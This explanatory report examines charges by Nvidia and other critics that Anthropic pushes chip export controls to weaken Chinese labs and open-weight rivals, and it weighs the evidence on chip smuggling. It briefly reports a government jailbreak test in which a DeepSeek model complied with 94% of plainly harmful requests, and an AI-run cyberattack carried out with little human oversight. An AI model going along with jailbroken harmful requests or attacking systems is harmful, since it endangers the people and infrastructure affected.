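# The accusation that Anthropic backs chip export controls to hold back Chinese and open-model rivals

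## What has Anthropic asked for on chip exports, and what reasons does it give?

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, and other critics accuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, of campaigning for limits on chip sales to China in order to weaken its competitors, especially Chinese labs and developers of freely downloadable models. Anthropic says it wants to keep authoritarian governments from using AI to gain military and surveillance power.

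### AI chips, export controls and open-weight models

An AI chip is a processor, usually an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) such as the H100, that developers use by the thousand to train AI models and then run them for customers. The computing power available for this is called compute. More compute tends to produce a better model, so developers have bought more of it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US government, cites an estimate that the compute behind notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

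China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, but their products lag. According to the submission, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 1.04 trillion operations a second per watt, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. Huawei can nominally match Nvidia's complete systems, but only by using much more electricity. It has more trouble making enough chips, because only about a fifth of its Ascend 910B chips came out free of defects and export restrictions keep China from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A year later, *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, cited an analysis that put Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power. Anthropic chose these figures to support its case, though they come mostly from outside analysts.

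Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence to sell them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips, and it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions have changed several times. Nvidia could sell China the H800, a reduced version of the H100, until October 2023, and the still weaker H20 until the Trump administration required a licence for it in April 2025. Smugglers evade the rules by moving chips into China through shell companies or third countries.

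Claude is a closed model, which customers can use only through Anthropic's service or its partners'. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released some of the best open-weight models. These laboratories need compute to train their models, so limiting chips for China in effect limits the supply of free alternatives to Claude. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, saves compute and costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

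### The diffusion rule and Anthropic's requests

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which was to take effect on 15 May. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) summarizes them. Close allies, in Tier 1, faced few restrictions, while adversaries such as China, in Tier 3, faced strict controls. Most other countries were in Tier 2, where buyers could get advanced chips up to a limit. Sales to these countries were limited because a chip sold to a shell company in one of them could end up in China.

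Anthropic endorsed the rule in its submission, announced on 30 April 2025, and asked the Trump administration to keep it with three changes. It wanted Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to be able to buy more chips through agreements between governments. A country with a high risk of smuggling would need such an agreement before it could host a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Tier 2 countries with secure data centres would have faced a looser rule than the one Biden's officials wrote.

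Anthropic also wanted a lower threshold for small orders. A Tier 2 buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count towards the rule's caps. A smuggler could therefore split a large purchase into several orders just under the threshold. Anthropic did not propose a number and suggested that the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee work one out. Finally, it asked for more funding and more analysts for BIS to enforce the rule.

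Anthropic also urged the government not to pause the rule during any revision, arguing that Chinese firms would use the gap to stockpile chips. It cited Nvidia's H20 as an example. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and Chinese firms had ordered another 1.3 million, for $16 billion, before the licence requirement came in. The submission's examples of smuggling included processors hidden in a fake pregnancy belly and GPUs packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales".

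Much of the submission concerns American industry. Anthropic wrote that the US share of world chip production has fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese firms have taken over the markets for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which Americans first commercialised. It argued that without controls, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw AI data centres abroad in the same way, and that within three to five years the US might depend on other countries for its own compute. There are too few chips and too little grid equipment to build at full scale both in the US and abroad, so a cap on foreign purchases steers construction to the US and, in Anthropic's words, to "American firms". This is an argument for industrial policy, and it doesn't depend on whether chips reach the Chinese army.

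The plea failed within weeks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and US allies, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

### Amodei's argument of January 2025

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the underlying case three months before the submission in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argues from the economics of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what looked like a small fraction of the cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Export controls seemed pointless if a Chinese company could do this under them, and the essay was a reply to that concern.

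Amodei's argument starts with scaling laws, the finding that a model improves smoothly as its developer spends more on training it. He gives made-up but typical numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware keep cutting the cost of each level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year. Developers put the savings into training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, and because smarter models are so valuable, total spending goes up.

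Given this trend, DeepSeek's result is much less surprising. Suppose a leading US model cost 8 units to train. If costs fall fourfold a year, matching it a year later should cost 2 units. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, was about two times weaker on the scaling curve, which would halve the expected cost to 1 unit, an eighth of the original. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on V3, and Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Unless Sonnet cost more than $48 million, eight times the figure for V3, DeepSeek had done no better than the trend. R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which was so new that small sums still bought large gains. Amodei thought that several companies could manage this stage for the moment, but that soon far fewer would.

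Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take "millions of chips" and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he did not expect it to stay in balance, since China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China could not get them, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and that lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI. He considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting the chips.

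Amodei did not think smuggling refuted this, because the quantities were too small. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips worth about $1 billion, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Some were legal to sell at the time and some were probably smuggled. Amodei argued that traders could hide $1 billion of business, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. The H20 figures that Anthropic gave the government in April support his argument. A million of the chips had gone to China in one year through ordinary legal sales, which makes it clear why he wanted the H20 banned as well, even though it is a poor chip for training.

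He also partly answered the charge of self-interest. He wrote that export controls were not "a way to duck the competition between the US and China", because companies in democracies would still need better models than China's. He did not see DeepSeek as an adversary. Its staff seemed to him to be smart, curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, and his concern was the government they answered to. In a footnote, he added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that China should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine. These arguments are about countries and don't address whether an American laboratory gains when its Chinese rivals run short of chips, though given the essay's account of scaling, it is hard to see how it would not.

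The most obvious objection to the argument is that China could steal the first such models almost at once, in which case a shortage of chips for training would not keep them in American hands. The person who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised this objection there. A reasonable answer from the same discussion is that China would probably still lack the compute to run stolen models on a competitive scale.

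### The case in May 2026

Sixteen months later, Anthropic had widened its argument from chips to every means by which Chinese laboratories keep up. *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month US lead by 2028, which it says could be reached with the right policies. US models were then at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, by estimates that Anthropic called uncertain. In the paper's bad scenario, the lead in 2028 is still a few months, and China makes up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster.

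Anthropic names three loopholes that keep the gap small. First, smugglers bring chips into China. Second, Chinese companies use data centres abroad to rent chips they cannot import, because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in Southeast Asia. Third, Chinese laboratories distil American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and harvesting the answers. In January 2025 Amodei declined to take a position on whether DeepSeek did this, but Anthropic has since called the practice industrial espionage and asked for legislation to make clear that it is illegal. The company says distillation also depends on chips, since a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to do it effectively.

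Anthropic now gives more concrete security reasons than before. It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to surveil and arrest others, and that capable AI could remove that dependence. It reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also points to its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together unaided. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

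Anthropic's newer argument is about safety. It says that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a comfortable lead would ease that pressure and give the US more influence in talks with China about AI safety. Anthropic says it supports such talks. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a well-known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. One DeepSeek model went along with 94% of the plainly harmful requests, while the American models tested for comparison went along with 8%. Anthropic thinks open-weight release makes this worse, because anyone who downloads a model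 can remove any safeguards it has.

Those figures are evidence about how careful Chinese laboratories are. The idea that a close race would make American laboratories careless is a plausible prediction, but export controls would reduce only the pressure that comes from China. In Anthropic's own good scenario for 2028, a few US laboratories share the frontier, and export controls would not stop them from racing each other.

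### The rules and bills of December 2026

The Trump administration loosened the rules to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Officials still license those sales case by case, although Nvidia has stopped making them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The allowance does not cover Blackwell, the generation after the H200. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the firm is located. Before that, Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026), though Trump officials disputed that the gap ever existed.

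The newest BIS rule covers rented chips and is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, since 19 November 2026 a seller anywhere in the world has needed a licence for advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

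The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American-owned companies are exempt. Anthropic thus has, on paper, much of what it wanted on foreign data centres. It also has the licence requirement for these five countries, which restores a small part of the diffusion rule, although the same document repeals most of it.

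Congress may go further. Anthropic supports three bills that lawmakers from both parties have attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would slow or stop the sale of the best chips to China and other adversaries. In September Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, described an 18-month review period before the Commerce Department could approve certain licences. Faisal's account of the December version has a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, a 30-day window in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips, and a provision on remote access.
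- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, so that diverted ones come to light.
- **The MATCH Act** is about the machines that make chips. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones and restrict sales by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so that a company such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted tools in China, where an earlier draft banned such work outright.

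In early September the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, urged Congress to remove all three bills from the defence package. Anthropic left the council over this, Curi reported. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time on 3 December. His was the last approval the bills needed to go into the package, according to Faisal, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, and none of the three bills was law.

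## What do Nvidia and other critics accuse Anthropic of?

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating threats, using regulation to beat its competitors, and wanting to suppress open-weight models. They often make these charges together, but someone can accept one and reject the other two. Many of the best-known quotations are about AI regulation in general, not chips.

### Nvidia and Anthropic in 2025

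The public quarrel began over chips on 1 May 2025, the day after Anthropic announced its submission on the diffusion rule. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales" and said that American firms should innovate instead. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* gives the full sentence, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", which follows a remark that China has half of the world's AI researchers. Read literally, the sentence means that export controls won't win the race for America. But it came amid a rebuke to Anthropic, and both outlets took it as an accusation against the company.

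Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". Anthropic stood by its submission and called the smuggling problem well documented.

At the VivaTech trade show in Paris in June, someone asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He described Amodei as believing that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Huang said developers who want AI to be safe should work openly and not "in a dark room". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that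 he had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well.

Amodei replied on 30 July on the technology podcast Big Technology. He rejected the idea that he thinks he alone can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry, calling it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He also called open source a "red herring", arguing that large language models are opaque even to people who have them. By August, Nvidia was accusing Anthropic of lobbying against open source. "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation", a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Anthropic responded by repeating its statement in support of chip export controls, which did not address that accusation.

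### Exaggerating the threat

Critics who make this charge object less to the smuggling stories than to Anthropic's warnings about what AI can do. In November 2025 the company reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and win rules that would shut out open-source competitors. LeCun made all three charges but did not mention chips.

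Huang made the charge more broadly in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* in July 2026, saying that some companies, which he did not name, hope for regulations "to their advantage". He also called it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and said the greater danger is scaring people away from using AI.

The conservative Heritage Foundation published a more specific argument by one of its directors, Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*. Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model was a dangerous cyber-weapon, and in June the White House blocked Fable, the supposedly safer version. A month later, Swanson writes, cheap Chinese open models may have nearly matched Fable's cyber abilities. He takes this as a reason to drop the fear and compete, but it could equally support Anthropic, which worried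 that Chinese laboratories would soon have such models. Swanson argues more convincingly that a warning about attacks alone is incomplete, because the same models have already found and patched thousands of vulnerabilities.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, suggests why an AI company might overstate the danger of its own product. Liu's argument appears in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which reprints an article from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Liu argues that if the public comes to see AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm. In Liu's account, the company then gains more influence over policy, competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and the company's valuation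 rises.

Amodei responds that he believes what he says. He told Big Technology that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer, that he has often described AI's benefits better than the self-declared optimists, and that he warns of risks because he expects AI to improve very fast. In August 2026 he wrote that the public's dislike of AI was "a crisis of trust" and that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, his own included, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Even if he is sincere, any given warning could still be wrong or exaggerated.

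### Regulation as a weapon against competitors

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made the economic argument that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and "other highly capitalized incumbents", because they can pay to clear hurdles that keep newcomers out of the market. On this view, the rules would have the same effect whether or not Amodei is sincere.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of bad faith. On 14 October 2025, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic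 agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Sacks's complaint was about state laws. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on them and then supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei (2025) replied a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. Amodei then brought chips into the exchange, writing that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves",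 and that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below some level of revenue or training cost. Sacks then wrote that a federal AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and that developers would have to wait for approval of their models while China's went ahead. Kahn (2026)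 sided mostly with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He granted that big restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small ones, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

The exemptions address the concern about startups well. They do less for the developer of a large open-weight model, who would fall under the same rules as Anthropic and might find them harder to meet. Swanson has this kind of competitor in mind when he predicts "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts". He also writes that Anthropic "may be getting exactly what they want", which is hard to reconcile with his own account of June 2026, when the government blocked Anthropic's model and Anthropic protested.

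### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

The dispute over open models escalated sharply in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was priced far below comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models, which "could lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". Officials had been exploring the idea for a year. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* says their options included putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese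 models liable for breaches. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi and said it had probably trained on Nvidia chips. Anthropic was therefore both the alleged victim of a Chinese laboratory and a likely beneficiary of a ban.

Huang published an open letter on 24 July, in his first ever post on X. About 25 companies had signed it, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. The list later grew to more than 200 names. It included Amazon, which backs Anthropic, and, after a weekend's hesitation, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories of the letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), make these main arguments:

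- Open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices, and keep customers from being tied to one supplier.
- Nobody can recall open weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace. But defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and a world with only a few closed models has "single points of failure".
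- Distillation is a normal technique. Where it is unlawful, targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with it.

The letter mentions neither China nor export controls, so Anthropic could have signed it without changing its position on chips. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Anthropic's refusal to sign led critics, including Sacks, to say the company was using safety to protect its business. Google and OpenAI also rely mainly on closed models, but they signed, which made Anthropic look worse.

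Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's site. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, and he called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He conceded that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He argued that a ban also wouldn't address either of his main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI. China could train such a model in secret and give it to its army without ever releasing it. The second is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

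He asked for three other measures:

- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with a crackdown on smuggling and workarounds;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

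Amodei's denial is narrow. He opposes forbidding Americans to use Chinese open models, but his measures on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to build good ones. He says himself that withholding chips hampers "the training of models that are out of reach of US law". Testing could also amount to a ban on capable open models if none could pass, although Amodei points to research that may make them safer. The critics are right that Anthropic's policies would leave the world with fewer powerful open models from China, although they are wrong that it called for a ban.

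According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, officials in Washington were talking about banning Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight. No one had proposed banning open-weight models as such. In response to the outcry in Silicon Valley, the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

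### The charge from China

Chinese critics address chip controls much more directly. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development that proposed further restrictions on China. He believed they would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. In the Global Times article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replied that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei saying that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation while wanting to hold China back. The newspaper also quoted an American investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic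 power with Anthropic".

*英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (roughly, "Behind the Nvidia hearing, the Anthropic faction's five-year hunt"; Sleepy, 2026), published on the Chinese portal ifeng on 5 December, makes a wider version of the charge. It claims that a network centred on Anthropic was behind nearly every round of restrictions on Nvidia since 2021. One example is Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, who urged a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 to keep H200-class chips out of China. Two days later the subcommittee's chairman introduced a bill to freeze the existing limits for 30 months. But Chhabra had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, and the first controls date from October 2022, when the company was under two years old. Anthropic may simply have hired people who already favoured controls.

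Lobbying filings confirm that Anthropic pushes for its position. It spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among the main subjects, and its lobbyists met White House and Commerce Department officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that this was more than Nvidia spent. The filings cover April to June and do not connect Anthropic with the official action that preceded Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November. Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026) traces that action to the secretary of state.

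### What the critics stand to gain

Nvidia has more money at stake in chip controls than any other critic. It sold China $12 billion of H20s in 2024, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock when the US government required a licence for them in April 2025. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. He called export controls "a failure" that had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He had also told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the diffusion rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China.

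Open-weight models are also good for Nvidia's business, because more companies need chips if many can build and run their own models. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, sees commercial motives on both sides: Nvidia gains a potentially massive market if Anthropic's rivals thrive, while Amodei has to persuade customers that Claude is worth a much higher price.

Several other critics have interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which signed the July letter, and Baker's investment firm, Atreides Management, signed it too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was hypocritical, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. The Global Times speaks for a government that the controls are meant to weaken. Nvidia's position is more complicated because Anthropic is also one of its customers.

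## Were Anthropic's smuggling claims "tall tales"?

In an April 2025 announcement, Anthropic claimed that documented smuggling cases involved "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips" and that smugglers had used fake baby bumps and live lobsters to get around export controls. Nvidia dismissed only the second claim as "tall tales". The smugglers who used these methods were real, but Anthropic had little reason to present them as smugglers of AI chips. Its first claim has held up, and the dollar figure now looks far too low.

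### The baby bump and the lobsters

PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* reports that customs officers caught a woman with 200 CPUs in a prosthetic belly in 2022, and two men bringing GPUs into China alongside live lobsters in 2023. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and AI developers do their heavy training on other chips, so the woman was almost certainly not carrying AI chips. The lobster case is less clear, because GPUs range from gaming cards to AI chips like the H100, and PC Gamer does not say which cards the men had. It adds that the cases did not specifically involve Nvidia's products. In *NVIDIA’s Chips Have Apparently Been Smuggled To China Through Live Lobsters*, Zuhair wrote that most of the GPU smuggling his site had previously covered involved consumer PC hardware.

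Anthropic wrote that the smugglers used these methods "to circumvent export controls", but neither account supports that motive. People also smuggle ordinary electronics to avoid import tax. The two stories were poor evidence for a submission about the H100.

Nvidia's denial was no better. The company called it a tall tale that anyone smuggles "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways, though people had hidden processors and graphics cards exactly like that. Nvidia was right that an AI server is too big to hide under clothing, but a shell company can order one and ship it as freight, and Anthropic had mentioned shell companies in its next sentence.

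### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some evidence of smuggling on a larger scale already existed. Deutscher (2026) recalls in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* that Singapore authorities arrested several people in March 2025 for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China. In August 2025 the US Justice Department had two Chinese nationals arrested in California over tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation published that month, describes middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and repair shops in China that salvage parts from banned GPUs. Although the trade breaks American law, the investigators found that in China it is "just a market".

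Chinese companies also use restricted chips without smuggling them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains the difference through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Before the BIS rule of November 2026, this arrangement was generally legal unless the owner of the chips was Chinese. Megaspeed may in effect have been a Chinese company. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees there.

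US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, which would be smuggling. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that mainland China has received only about 40,000 H200s since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025.

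The 50,000 missing chips do not prove smuggling. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A report from late November 2026 is stronger evidence, because it places restricted chips inside China. Bloomberg found them at a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and traced one rack of GB300s, from the Blackwell generation, back to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). At least some of the chips reportedly belong to a company controlled by Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive.

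### Prosecutions and Chinese laboratories

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, with smuggling the company's AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion or more. Grunewald notes that these would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to believe that one little-known firm was running all of them there. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, faces charges of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

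Two people who know Alice Huang gave an even larger figure to The Information, a technology news site. They said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Both sources are anonymous, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought. But if the prosecutors are right about where the OBON shipments went, those alone were worth several times Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of millions".

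In July 2026, amid the White House's accusations against Moonshot, a BIS spokesperson told Axios that the bureau was investigating possible violations involving Blackwell chips. In November researchers reported finding "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such a fingerprint can reveal which chip a laboratory used, but a Blackwell chip rented legally in Malaysia would presumably leave the same fingerprint.

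Chinese financing filings are more useful here because they give a location. According to these filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Nvidia's retreat from its denials

Huang reportedly told Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's chips to China, although Singapore had made its arrests earlier that month. He said much the same in mid-May, two weeks after the "tall tales" statement. Also in May, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Huang later explained the block to senators, saying that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments and "we got the impression they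 didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). So within two months of ridiculing Anthropic, Nvidia distrusted a large customer enough to block it. The block doesn't seem to have worked very well. Deutscher cites a New York Times report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after imposing it.

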